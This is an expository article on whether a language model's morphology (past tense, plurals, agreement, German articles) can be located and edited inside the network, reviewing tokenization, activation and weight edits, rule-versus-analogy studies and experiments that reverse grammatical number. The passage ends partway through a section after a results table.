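# Editing the Grammar a Language Model Has Learned: Whether Morphology Can Be Located and Changed Inside a Network

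## Morphology, language models and what an edit changes

Morphology is the structure of words, including how English forms "walked" from "walk" and "children" from "child". Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce forms like these with few mistakes. They learn to do so from text, without anyone programming a grammar into them. Editing a model's morphology means intervening inside the trained network, without ordinary retraining, so that it inflects words differently. Researchers use such edits to study how a network stores grammar. If an edit changes one part of the grammar and leaves the rest intact, that is evidence that the network stores that part separately.

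### Inflection, paradigms and agreement

Inflection changes a word's form to mark a grammatical feature such as number, tense, case, gender or person. Each feature has values; number in English is either singular or plural. The dictionary form of a word is its lemma. *Morphologically Aware Word-Level Translation* (2020) uses the example of "run", which is the lemma of "run", "runs", "ran" and "running". A word's forms, arranged by feature, make up its paradigm. Each position in the paradigm is a cell, so "ran" fills the past-tense cell of "run". In *CommonMorph*, a paper on a platform for documenting word forms, Mahmudi, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) call a group of lemmas with the same pattern an inflection class. The English regular verbs are one such class. Most of the world's languages inflect more heavily than English, which has small paradigms.

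Forms and cells do not always correspond one to one. One grammatical element can have several forms, called allomorphs. English has "a" and "an", and the past ending sounds different in "walked", "begged" and "wanted". German has several plural endings, as in "Tage" (days), "Kinder" (children) and "Autos" (cars), and a learner has to memorise many of them noun by noun. A single form can also fill several cells, which is called syncretism. "Walked" is both a past tense ("she walked") and a past participle ("she has walked"), whereas "sing" has separate forms for these, "sang" and "sung".

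The German word for "the" is an extreme case. Its form depends on the gender of the noun and on its case, which marks the noun's role in the sentence: nominative for the subject, accusative for the direct object, dative for the indirect object and genitive for the possessor. Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, use the singular articles as a test of what language models know about grammar:

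| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

In the singular, the German definite article has only six forms for twelve combinations of gender and case. "Der" is used before a masculine subject and before a feminine noun in the dative or genitive, so a reader cannot tell the gender or case from the form alone.

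The article has to match its noun. This is an example of agreement, the requirement that one word's form fit a feature of another. English verbs agree with their subjects in number. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, gives the example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the verb agrees with "keys" even though the singular "cabinet" is closer. Linguists call a misleading noun like "cabinet" an attractor, and use attractors to test whether a model tracks the subject or relies on the nearest noun.

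### From text to a score for the next word

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network, and most of them learn by predicting the next word. According to Millière, an untrained model does no better than chance. After each prediction, the training procedure compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the error. The model learns grammar because it helps with prediction, even though nobody marks subjects or tenses in the text.

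Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, follow the words "The man I saw yesterday" through Pythia-70m, a small model that its makers released for research. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, items from a fixed vocabulary, which has 50,304 entries in this model. Each of the five words here happens to be one token. The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of 512 numbers. This is the token's first hidden state, and the model's six layers revise it one after another. Each layer makes two additions:

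r(j, ℓ) = r(j, ℓ − 1) + O(j, ℓ) + m(j, ℓ)

Here r(j, ℓ) is the hidden state of token j after layer ℓ, O is what the attention heads add, and m is what the MLP (multilayer perceptron, the feed-forward part of the layer) adds. Since each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, information from the embedding can survive to the last layer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

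Attention heads are the only components that move information from one token to another. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each hidden state. It multiplies each token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones to get scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to sum the value vectors. If the score between "yesterday" and the earlier token "man" is high, the head copies information about "man" into the hidden state of "yesterday". The MLP works on each token separately. One matrix expands the hidden state into a longer vector, a nonlinear function acts on its entries, and another matrix shrinks the result back to the original size. Each entry of the longer vector is an MLP neuron, and its value is the neuron's activation.

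The output layer compares the last token's final hidden state with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. A better match gives a higher score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities.

Solinsky and Pakhomov's working hypothesis about agreement uses all these parts. The embedding of "man" contains a marking for "singular noun". A head in some layer weights the subject heavily and copies the marking to "yesterday", in a form that amounts to "singular verb next". The stored vectors for "is", "says" and "does" contain the same marking, so these verbs score higher than "are", "say" and "do". If the hypothesis is right, a researcher could make the model produce the wrong verb by interfering at any of these points.

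### Whole words and pieces of words

That example was easy because every word was one token. Tokenizers generally keep frequent words whole and split rare ones into pieces, using statistics without regard to morphology. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), the tokenizer of Meta's Llama-2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". In Pythia's vocabulary, "go" is item 564 and "goes" is item 4566, and these numbers don't show that the words are related. "Uphold" is one token, while "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds".

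For a linguist, "walked" is "walk" plus "-ed". If the word has its own token, the model receives no sign of those two parts. It has to learn from usage that one token is the past tense of another, just as it must for "go" and "went", and it can produce the form by giving that token a high score. If the past tense has no token of its own, the model must predict two or more tokens in a row, typically some form of the stem and then an ending. Both cases occur in Llama-3.1-8B. Among past-tense forms whose base form is a single token, Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz (2025) report in *Vocab Diet* that about 600 had their own token and about 2,900 did not. One grammatical rule may therefore correspond to two different operations in the network, and an edit to one of them could miss the other.

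Splitting words into pieces also causes trouble in the input, since the model has to reassemble them. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, took words that have their own token in Llama2-7B and fed them to the model in two pieces. They then compared the late hidden state at the last piece with the one that the intact word produces. After "ad" plus "vanced", the model's predictions for the next word were almost the same as after "advanced". The model failed to reassemble "advance" plus "d", even though that split is much closer to the one a grammarian would make. It predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word rather than as an ending.

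In Llama2-7B, most of the reassembly of a word from its pieces happens in the second layer. Attention heads send a signal from the earlier piece to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last piece's own embedding. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and the MLP played the same roles in twelve models, though in some of them reassembly took up to ten layers. An edit to the grammar of a longer word may therefore have no complete word to act on if it is made at the first piece or in too early a layer. Many experimenters avoid this problem. Solinsky and Pakhomov measured agreement on 367 verbs whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens, a sensible choice that limits their results to fairly common verbs.

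### Three targets of an edit

"Changing the past tense" can mean three different things. A feature-value edit makes the model treat a present context as past. The forms it produces are all good English, only in the wrong place. A rule edit changes which form the past tense takes, for every verb that the rule covers: regular verbs might take "-en" instead of "-ed". A single-word edit changes one verb, so that the past of "go" becomes "goed" and every other verb stays as it was. With ideal edits, the model would complete four test sentences like this:

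| | Every day she (walk) | Yesterday she (walk) | Every day she (go) | Yesterday she (go) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | walks | walked | goes | went |
| Feature-value edit | walked | walked | went | went |
| Rule edit | walks | walken | goes | went |
| Single-word edit | walks | walked | goes | goed |

Most of the cells in the table stay the same, and a test of the edit should check them as well as the ones that change. If a model now produces "walken", the cause could be a rule edit or a single-word edit to "walk". Finding out which requires testing other verbs, preferably ones not used to make the edit, or invented ones, as in the wug test that linguists give to children. If "went" also turned into "goen", the edit would have affected more than the regular verbs. Such effects on cases outside the intended change are called spillover.

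What counts as spillover depends on how exactly the researcher has described the change. Regular verbs have the same form in the past tense and the past participle, and a network might never have learned to distinguish the two. It is better to decide before running the test whether the rule edit should also turn "she has walked" into "she has walken".

The three targets also differ in the tokens they require. A feature-value edit only shifts probability between forms the model already produces. "Walken" and "goed" are unlikely to have tokens of their own, so a rule edit has to lower the score of the single token "walked", raise "walk" in a context where the bare stem is normally wrong, and then add the new ending. A rule edit might fail more because of tokenization than because of how the model stores the past tense.

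### Activation edits, weight edits and fine-tuning

An activation edit changes hidden states or neuron outputs while the model runs. Busigin and Pinter used one kind, called activation patching, in their experiments on split words. They ran the model on "po" plus "or", which it assembles well, and saved the output of the second layer's attention heads at the last piece. Then they ran it on "err" plus "or", which it assembles badly, and replaced the corresponding output with the saved one. The late hidden state now resembled that of "poor" instead of "error". Across thousands of such pairs, the swap closed 53% of the gap between a failed and a successful assembly. The swap did not change the weights, so the next run without it would be normal.

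A weight edit changes the parameters themselves, and it lasts. Drechsel and colleagues write theirs as

W̃ = W + α · dec(h)

where W stands for the selected weights, dec(h) for a learned direction with one number for each of those weights, and α for the size of the step. From then on the change affects every sentence that the model processes, whether or not it contains the construction that the researcher had in mind. Methods for rewriting single facts in a model, such as where a landmark stands, also belong to this family.

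Fine-tuning also changes the weights, by training the model further on new text. Someone could collect thousands of sentences with "walken" and train on them until the model used the form. Training would change the weights wherever doing so reduced the error, so researchers would learn little about where the old form had been. With an edit, researchers specify the place or direction of the change, so they can learn about the network from whether the edit works. The two methods can overlap, though. Drechsel and colleagues learn their direction from gradients, which also drive ordinary training, and then apply it as a single addition.

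In principle, researchers can use either activation edits or weight edits on any of the three targets, but each kind suits some targets better than others. A feature value, such as whether a subject is singular or plural, belongs to one occurrence of a word in one sentence, and so does a hidden state. A rule, or the past tense of "go", applies across all sentences, as the weights do. A researcher who used only activation edits to make a model form the past tense with "-en" would have to intervene every time a past-tense verb was due.

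### Why grammar makes a good test

An edit to a language model's past tense can be checked exactly, because the paradigm specifies which forms should change and which should not. Many other changes people would like to make, such as making a model slightly more polite, have no exact right answer. Linguists test grammar with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one feature, one of them grammatical and the other not. Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, cite a pair from BLiMP, a widely used English benchmark: "Many girls insulted themselves" and "Many girls insulted herself". The experimenter compares the probabilities the model assigns to "themselves" and "herself" instead of asking it which sentence is correct, since answering that question takes more than grammar, and Millière reports that such questions can underestimate a model's knowledge.

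Models also usually get agreement right before any editing. Graichen and colleagues reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformers, and in the BLiMP results they collected, median accuracy was above 85% in every agreement category. When an edited model gets agreement wrong, the edit is therefore a likely cause. Yet only 19% of the studies they reviewed intervened in a model. Much of the other work trains probes, small classifiers that read a property such as number from the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but testing whether the model uses it requires changing the information and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

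Minimal pairs are less reliable for rare words. After "The dogs that the cat sees", Pythia-70m gives the incorrect "shoots" a probability of 0.00007 and the correct "shoot" 0.00005. Solinsky and Pakhomov attribute this difference to noise, since such errors do not occur among the likely verbs. They therefore take the logarithm of the ratio between the two forms' probabilities for each of their 367 verbs and give likelier verbs more weight in the total. They also penalize edits that change the probability of the verb appearing in either form. Without that penalty, an edit could look successful because it made "walken" likelier than "walked", even if it made both so improbable that the model would hardly ever produce either.

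## Rules, stored forms and analogy, and how an edit could tell them apart

A rule can be edited only if the network contains something like one. Correct output does not guarantee that it does, because a model could produce "walked" in at least three ways.

A language model could have learned the rule that adding "-ed" to a verb forms its past tense. Such a rule refers to abstract features such as "verb" and "past" rather than to particular words, so it applies to verbs that were not in the training data just as it applies to "walk". The model would have to store exceptions such as "went" separately.

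The model could instead have memorised "walked", along with the contexts it occurs in, and done the same for "jumped" and thousands of other forms. A plain store like this has no links between verbs and no entry for a new verb.

Analogy also starts from stored forms, but it extends them to new words by similarity. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) define it as a proportion in which the new form relates to its base as a known form relates to a similar base. Given the invented verb "plink", a model using analogy would form "plinked" because "blink" has "blinked". But "plink" also resembles "drink" and "sink", which have "drank" and "sank", so "plank" would also be possible.

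### The past-tense dispute

In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland presented a small neural network that learned to turn the sound of an English verb into the sound of its past tense. No rules were programmed into it, but it handled both regular and irregular verbs, including many it had not been trained on. They argued that orderly behaviour can come from a mechanism with no explicit rules.

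Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that the network's mistakes on unfamiliar verbs counted against this. It gave "membled" as the past tense of "mail", for example, an error no English speaker would make. Pinker and others later defended a dual-mechanism view, in which speakers form regular past tenses by rule and retrieve irregular ones from memory, where similar words such as "sing" and "ring" can influence each other. Today's language models rarely produce errors like "membled", but that does not settle whether they have learned a rule.

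### Wug tests of language models

If a model correctly inflects a word that nobody has used before, it cannot have simply stored the form. Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 invented words in four languages in *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs*. They accepted any of the five answers that speakers gave most often, except in Turkish, where only one form is possible. On the English past tense, GPT-3.5 scored 83% with its best prompt. The average annotator scored 88%, and a simple program that learns prefix and suffix changes from examples scored 100%. On German plurals, GPT-3.5 scored 89%, about the rate at which German speakers agreed with each other. It did much worse on Tamil and Turkish.

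GPT-3.5 gave "blushed" as the past tense of "blus" and "fried" as the past tense of "fride". Weissweiler and colleagues take this as a sign that the model does not apply a rule to a stem, since a rule would have left the stem unchanged. That is plausible but not conclusive, because a model that treated "blus" as a misspelling of "blush" and then applied a rule would also give "blushed".

Two later studies disagree about what makes a language hard for these models. In *Morphology Matters*, Dang, Raviv and Galke (2024) had native speakers judge answers in six languages. The speakers rated 64% of GPT-3.5's answers and 74% of GPT-4's as correct, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both models did best in Vietnamese, which does not inflect words, so the right answer is often the invented word unchanged. Dang and colleagues concluded that the complexity of a language's morphology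 matters more than the amount of training text. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues, 2025) reached roughly the opposite conclusion from four languages, using the number of speakers as a stand-in for the amount of text. Both studies covered so few languages that one unusual language could change the result.

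Pantelidou and colleagues also compared six models with 160 speakers on the plurals of 30 invented nouns per language. BERT, a much older model, failed almost completely, but the others did about as well as people. Four models scored 100% in Spanish, where speakers averaged 96%. In English, the models did significantly better than the speakers, who averaged 85%.

This shows that the models do not rely on stored forms alone, but it does not show that they use a rule. The experimenters made the test words by changing the first consonant of a real noun, which gave "mucumber", "rospital" and "bocket". Every invented word therefore has a real neighbour whose plural the model knows, and analogy with "cucumbers" gives "mucumbers", just as a rule would. Rule and analogy predict different plurals only where the neighbour is irregular. For "sungus", some models and some people answered "sungi", evidently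 on the pattern of "fungi", instead of the expected "sunguses".

### Where rules and analogy disagree

Hofmann and colleagues built an experiment around such disagreements. English turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". Adjectives in "-able" mostly take "-ity" ("availability") and adjectives in "-ish" take "-ness" ("selfishness"), while those in "-ive" and "-ous" are split between the two. They chose GPT-J, an openly available language model, because its training text is public, and fitted two much simpler models to the relevant words in that text. One extracts explicit rules and applies the most reliable rule that matches a new word. The other stores all the words and chooses a suffix by comparing the new word with them. Each model came in two versions, one that counted each word once and one that counted every occurrence.

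All the models then chose between "-ity" and "-ness" for 200 invented adjectives, 50 for each ending. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the better version of each simple model agreed with GPT-J:

| Adjective ending | Rule model | Analogy model |
|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3 | 89.3 |
| -ish | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| -ive | 66.2 | 68.8 |
| -ous | 65.7 | 70.3 |

The regular endings don't distinguish the two simple models, so most research on subject-verb agreement, which is also very regular, does little to answer this question. On the variable endings, the analogy model is slightly closer to GPT-J, but for "-ive" its lead over the better rule model is not statistically significant.

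A second test gives stronger evidence. If GPT-J produced "selfishness" by rule, the noun's frequency in the training text should not matter. Hofmann and colleagues took adjectives for which the text contains only one of the two possible nouns and measured how much more probable GPT-J made the real noun than the unused alternative. The margin was larger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred ten times or fewer. This held for all ten adjective endings tested, including the most regular.

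They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule. That seems too strong, because a transformer's layers add their contributions together. A rule and a memory of the individual word could both raise the score of "selfishness", and frequent nouns would still score higher. The result does show that GPT-J keeps traces of individual regular forms, which is inconsistent with a strict dual-mechanism view. But the result concerns derivation, the making of new words, and inflection might work differently.

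### Irregular patterns and incomplete paradigms

Some patterns in a paradigm have no obvious rule behind them. The Spanish verb "poner" (to put) has the stem "pong-" in "pongo" (I put) and in all six present subjunctive forms, which are used, for example, to express wishes and doubts. The remaining present-tense forms have "pon-", as in "pones" and "pone". Linguists call this pattern L-shaped, after the cells it fills in a table of forms. Neither meaning nor sound explains why "pongo" shares its stem with the subjunctive.

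Kakolu Ramarao, Tang and Baer-Henney (2026), in *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans*, trained five kinds of small transformer to inflect Spanish verbs character by character. In one condition, a tenth of the training verbs were L-shaped, which is close to their share of real Spanish verbs. In that condition, the three designs that ignored the order of the grammatical tags in the input chose the right stem for 68% to 75% of the forms of L-shaped verbs that were not in their training data. Their accuracy also differed from cell to cell as one would expect from the L shape.

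On 15 invented verbs, the same three designs produced the expected stem in 79% to 88% of the subjunctive forms but in at most 4% of the first-person forms like "pongo". Of 107 Spanish speakers who had taken the same test in an earlier study, more extended the stem to the first person (37%) than to the subjunctive (27% to 29%). The models had apparently learned that the subjunctive has its own stem, which is a simpler generalisation than the L-shaped pattern. However, the invented verbs alternate between sounds, such as "f" and "p", that do not alternate in Spanish verbs. Kakolu Ramarao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have failed because of these unfamiliar alternations and not because of the paradigm.

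Exceptions can also make similar regular words harder to learn. The Japanese verb "taberu" (to eat) has the past tense "tabeta". By the same pattern, "shaberu" (to chat) would become "shabeta", but its past tense is "shabetta", with a doubled consonant. In *When Irregularity Helps*, Zhang (2026) trained and tested two character-level transformers on a set of 3,958 Japanese verbs, of which only 37 belong to the "shaberu" class. Removing those 37 verbs from the training and test data raised one system's accuracy from 97.73% to 99.75%. Removing all 157 irregular verbs raised it only to 98.95%, according to Zhang's follow-up paper, *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026). Zhang concludes that this class, rather than irregularity in general, disrupts learning.

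The percentages make the effect look larger than it is. The test set contained only about 390 verbs, so 99.75% and 98.95% correspond to one error and four. For the second system, the first paper reports 99.98% after the small class was removed. A test set of that size cannot produce this figure, since a single error lowers accuracy by a quarter of a point. The follow-up gives 98.98%, or four errors, the same number as after all irregular verbs were removed. Zhang ran each removal once, and when the same systems were trained five times on the full data, their accuracy had a standard deviation of about three errors.

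Another of Zhang's findings is more secure. Over those five runs, the 37 verbs made up 0.9% of the data but accounted for 30% of the errors in one system and 43% in the other. The model typically left out the doubled consonant and so treated the verb like "taberu". Either analogy with the many similar verbs or a rule for verbs in "-eru" that the model applied too widely would lead to this mistake.

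The course of training does not settle the matter either. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect form, such as "books" and "book" after "I love", in copies of Pythia and OLMo 3 models saved at different stages of training. The Pythia models began to prefer correct forms within the first 100 million of their 300 billion training tokens. The preference levelled off between one and ten billion tokens, when correct forms were roughly 30 to 35 times as probable as incorrect ones. This early start could reflect a general rule, but a model that had only memorised the test words would also have learned them early, because they were real and mostly common.

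All these studies infer a mechanism from output. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a study with made-up languages, that plausible output does not reveal the process behind it. A rule with enough exceptions can produce nearly the same answers as a large enough store of examples. An edit provides different evidence because the researcher changes how the model treats some words and then observes which other words are affected.

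### What each account predicts for an edit

Suppose a researcher wants the past tense to end in "-en" instead of "-ed" and computes a weight edit from a narrow group of similar verbs, such as "walk", "talk" and "stalk".

If the network forms regular past tenses by rule, and the edit has changed that rule, the edit should affect every regular verb. "Invite" should change as much as "walk", and so should the invented verb "plink". Other verb forms that depend on the same rule, which may include the participle in "she has invited", should change too. "Went" should stay the same, because on this account exceptions are stored separately.

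If the network stores each form separately, "walk" and "talk" should change and "invite" should not. An edit could also spread in a way that makes no grammatical sense. The network might store "der" without recording which case and gender it marks. An edit aimed at "der" before masculine subjects would then also affect "der" before feminine nouns in the dative. Drechsel and colleagues look for this kind of spread in their work on the German articles.

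Under analogy, an edit should affect a verb less the less it resembles the verbs the edit was computed from. "Balk" would change almost as much as "walk", "look" rather less, and "invite" hardly at all. Irregular verbs could change too. An edit computed from "link" and "blink" might well alter "drink", which a change to the "-ed" rule should not affect.

A narrow group is important because if the researcher computed the edit from verbs of every kind, each remaining verb would resemble some verb in the group, and the researcher couldn't tell analogy from a rule.

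An edit that spreads from "walk" and "talk" to "invite" and "plink" is good evidence that these verbs share some part of the network. Even with a narrow group, an edit that fails to spread is weaker evidence that the verbs are stored separately. The researcher may have changed the wrong layer, or the edit may have been too small to affect verbs on which the model was more certain. Differences in tokenization between the verbs could also stop it from spreading.

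Rules can also be hard to distinguish from analogy. The rule model in the adjective study contained narrow rules, including one for adjectives ending in "-tive", and a network with hundreds of narrow rules would behave much like one that works by analogy. The best clue is whether an edit's effect stops abruptly, because a rule applies equally to every word that meets its condition and to no others, whereas the effect of analogy weakens gradually as words become less similar.

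### Five checks on an edit

The most basic check is whether the edit has made "walken" more probable than "walked", as intended. The combined probability of the two forms should also stay about the same as before, as Solinsky and Pakhomov's penalty requires.

The next test is whether the edit transfers to words that were not used to compute it. These should include words that resemble the edited ones, words that do not, and invented words. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) goes further by using invented token vectors instead of invented spellings.

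The third check is consistency across the paradigm. In the Spanish models, a stem can appear in the subjunctive of a new verb but not in the first person, so testing only the subjunctive would miss the gap.

The fourth check is for side effects, or spillover. The edit may change irregular verbs, other tenses or agreement. It may also reduce the model's general quality, which shows up when the model assigns a lower probability to ordinary text than before.

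Finally, the researcher should compare the edit with random edits of equal size. A large enough change in any direction will disturb a network, and some of the disturbance will favour the new form by chance. The size of a weight edit ΔW is usually measured as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, written ‖ΔW‖. The researcher draws random changes R for the same weights, scales each one so that ‖R‖ = ‖ΔW‖, and repeats all the tests with them. For an activation edit, the researcher uses random vectors of the same length. If the random edits also produce "walken" in a fair number of cases, the original edit's score is weak evidence of where the past tense is located in the network.

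The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of test sentences in which the "-en" form is more probable than the usual past tense, for an edit computed from 20 verbs similar to "walk":

| Test verbs | No edit | Edit | Random edits (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 20 verbs behind the edit ("walk") | 0 | 92 | 2 |
| Similar regular verbs ("balk") | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Other regular verbs ("invite") | 0 | 4 | 3 |
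| Invented verbs ("plink") | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Irregular verbs ("go") | 0 | 3 | 2 |

This edit easily passes the check on the target but fails the one on transfer, because it does barely better than a random change on verbs outside the group of 20. Both "go" and "invite" stayed the same because the edit affected almost nothing beyond its own 20 verbs. Someone who tested only the first and last rows, where "walk" changed and "go" did not, could therefore mistake this for a precise edit to the regular past tense. Stored forms are the most likely explanation here. Analogy would be the better explanation if "balk" had reached 60 while "invite" stayed at 4.

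## Grammatical number as a value that can be reversed

English number has only two values, so the obvious goal of a feature-value edit is to change one into the other and see whether the verb changes to agree. A researcher first has to find where the hidden states contain number. Probes can help, but a model doesn't necessarily use all the information a probe can detect.

### What probes can read

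Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. They used 19 models for English and six each for Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At every layer, one probe predicted a word's inflectional feature, such as plural or past tense, and another predicted its lemma. Most of the results come from linear probes, which compute a score for each answer as a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state and pick the answer with the highest score.

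A probe can also succeed by memorising individual words, even if the hidden states of plural words share nothing that marks them as plural. To measure this, Li and Subramani gave every word form a random label and trained the same kind of probe on those labels, which it could learn only by memorising. They call the difference between the two probes' accuracies selectivity.

In English, linear probes identified the inflection with about 90% to 100% accuracy at every layer. Accuracy was similar in the other languages except Turkish, where it was between 80% and 90%. Selectivity was around 40 to 60 percentage points, so memorisation explains only part of the success. For lemmas, accuracy started at 80% to 100% and fell with depth, in Turkish from 95% to 25%. Selectivity stayed close to zero at every layer, which suggests that the probes were mostly memorising words, even in the early layers.

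Li and Subramani suggest that models keep inflectional features because these constrain which forms can come next, and gradually discard the identity of the current word. If so, number would be available for editing at any depth. But the lemma probes had a harder task, as Li and Subramani acknowledge, because there are far more lemmas than inflectional categories, and rare lemmas cause many of the errors. This could explain part of the difference in accuracy between the lemma and inflection probes.

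### Why a readable feature may go unused

A linear probe finds whatever pattern separates plural words from singular ones, even if that pattern is left over from the embedding and no later layer uses it. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that some of the ways Pythia-70m marks plural nouns don't affect its verbs. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, a 2022 paper by Lasri and colleagues, takes its title from this distinction between containing number and using it.

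Li and Subramani also changed the hidden states. For instance, they subtracted the average hidden state of past-tense verbs from that of "-ing" forms and added a multiple of the difference to the hidden state of "jumped". In most models, a moderate multiple was enough for their own probe to classify the result as an "-ing" form, but they did not check what the model would write.

This matters because a linear probe is easy to move. If w is the probe's weight vector, adding a vector v at strength λ changes its score by λ(w · v). If v and w point in roughly the same direction, a large enough λ will always flip the probe, whatever the rest of the network does with the altered state. The experiment confirms that two methods of finding the "-ing" direction agree. In models that compress their hidden states into few dimensions in the middle layers, steering worked less well in those layers even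 by this lenient standard, although the probes remained accurate.

### Erasing and reversing a feature

Suppose that singular and plural hidden states differ along a single direction, given by a vector u of length one. The dot product u · h then measures how far a hidden state h extends along u. Erasing the feature means subtracting that component, which is a projection:

h' = h − (u · h)u

Subtracting it twice reverses the feature. This is a reflection:

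h' = h − 2(u · h)u

If a hidden state has only two entries, h = (2, 1), and u = (0.6, 0.8), the component of h along u is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Erasure gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a component of 0 along u. Reflection gives (−0.4, −2.2), which has a component of −2. All three vectors have the same component, 1, at right angles to u, so both edits preserve any information the model stores in that direction. If positive values along u meant plural, the reflected state would be singular by the same margin as the original was plural.

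When a model has to choose between "is" and "are", erasing all its information about the subject's number should lower its accuracy to about 50%, while reversing the number should lower it to nearly 0%. Accuracy near 0% is more convincing because many kinds of damage can lower accuracy to chance, but a model that is consistently wrong must still be using information about number.

Reflection in this simple form also assumes that singular and plural lie on opposite sides of zero. If singular nouns had values around 3 and plural nouns values around 7, reflection would produce −3 and −7, which the network may never have encountered. The remedy is to reflect around the average hidden state μ:

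h' = h − 2[u · (h − μ)]u

With an average of 5 along u, this edit swaps 3 and 7.

### Reversing number in BERT

The first edit to reverse agreement almost completely was in BERT, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) hid the main verb in sentences such as "The author that the teacher admires is happy" and compared the probabilities BERT gave to "is" and "are".

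They did not assume that a single direction contains all the information about number. They trained a linear probe to tell singular from plural subjects, took its weights as the first direction, and erased that direction from the data. A second probe, trained on what remained, supplied the next direction, and so on. Each edit then changed the components along all k directions b₁ to bₖ at once, with a strength α:

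h' = h − α[(b₁ · h)b₁ + … + (bₖ · h)bₖ]

Here α = 1 is erasure and α = 2 is reflection. The edit had the strongest effect with eight directions and α = 5, when applied to every word's hidden state in layer 8. BERT chose the correct verb in 91.7% of the sentences before this edit and the wrong verb in 84.6% after it.

An α of 5 reverses each component and makes it four times as large, so in the example above the component along u would go from 2 to −8. Hao and Linzen tried values of 2, 3 and 5 and report the same pattern for each, with weaker effects at lower values. The 84.6% therefore shows how much these directions can control the verb under a strong intervention, and a plain reflection has less effect.

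Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this type of intervention in 2021. According to Hao and Linzen, the largest effect in that study was no more than 35 percentage points, and other earlier studies also found small effects. In their view, those results made linear directions seem like only a small part of what models use, whereas subject number in BERT depends on them entirely. The comparison with the 2021 study is not quite fair, because Ravfogel and colleagues edited information about relative clauses. This affects the verb's number only indirectly, so a smaller effect was to be expected.

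The edit's success also depended on where in the sentence Hao and Linzen made it. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only the word "author" shows the subject's number. Editing its hidden state in any layer up to the sixth brought accuracy close to zero. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also shows the subject's number. Editing "author" alone or together with "admires" then had no effect, apparently because BERT had already spread the information to other words. In the last three layers, edits based on the subject's hidden states had no effect. But when Hao and Linzen computed the directions from the position of the missing verb and edited layer 12 there, accuracy fell to 7.6%.

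Information about number therefore moves from the subject to the verb. An edit at the wrong place can fail even though the model uses the information the researcher was looking for. Hao and Linzen point out that their method can never prove that a model does not use a linear encoding.

Editing words other than nouns and verbs along the eight number directions did not make BERT's predictions of those words any worse, while editing them along eight random directions increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of 53. This is weaker evidence that the number directions contain only number than it appears, because the size of an edit depends on how large a component the hidden state already has along the edited directions. A word such as "happy" may have hardly any component along the number directions, so the random edit may have changed the hidden states much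 more, even though it also used eight directions.

Hao and Linzen obtained similar results with 25 copies of BERT that other researchers had trained from different random starting points, so the main result does not depend on one particular network. But all their sentences follow the same template, and other cues might influence the verb in ordinary text.

### One axis in six models

BERT is a small, old model that does not write text from left to right. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looked for a number direction in six models that do write this way, from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Qwen2.5, with 32 billion. The prompts were phrases such as "The key to the cabinets", in which the attractor ("cabinets") always differs in number from the subject ("key"). For each prompt, Schiffman added the model's scores for "are" and "were" and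 subtracted its scores for "is" and "was".

For a direction to be useful, the hidden states must vary along it from prompt to prompt, and moving a hidden state along it must change the verb score. Schiffman's method ranks directions by combining both measurements. In every model, one direction scored far higher than the rest. It was close to the direction found by a much simpler method, which subtracts the average singular hidden state from the average plural one.

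The table gives the probability, rounded to two decimals, that a plural prompt receives a higher plural score than a singular prompt. A value of 1 means the plural prompt always scores higher, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the singular prompt always scores higher.

| Model | No edit | Axis reversed | Axis erased | Only the axis kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
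| GPT-2 Medium | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.95 |

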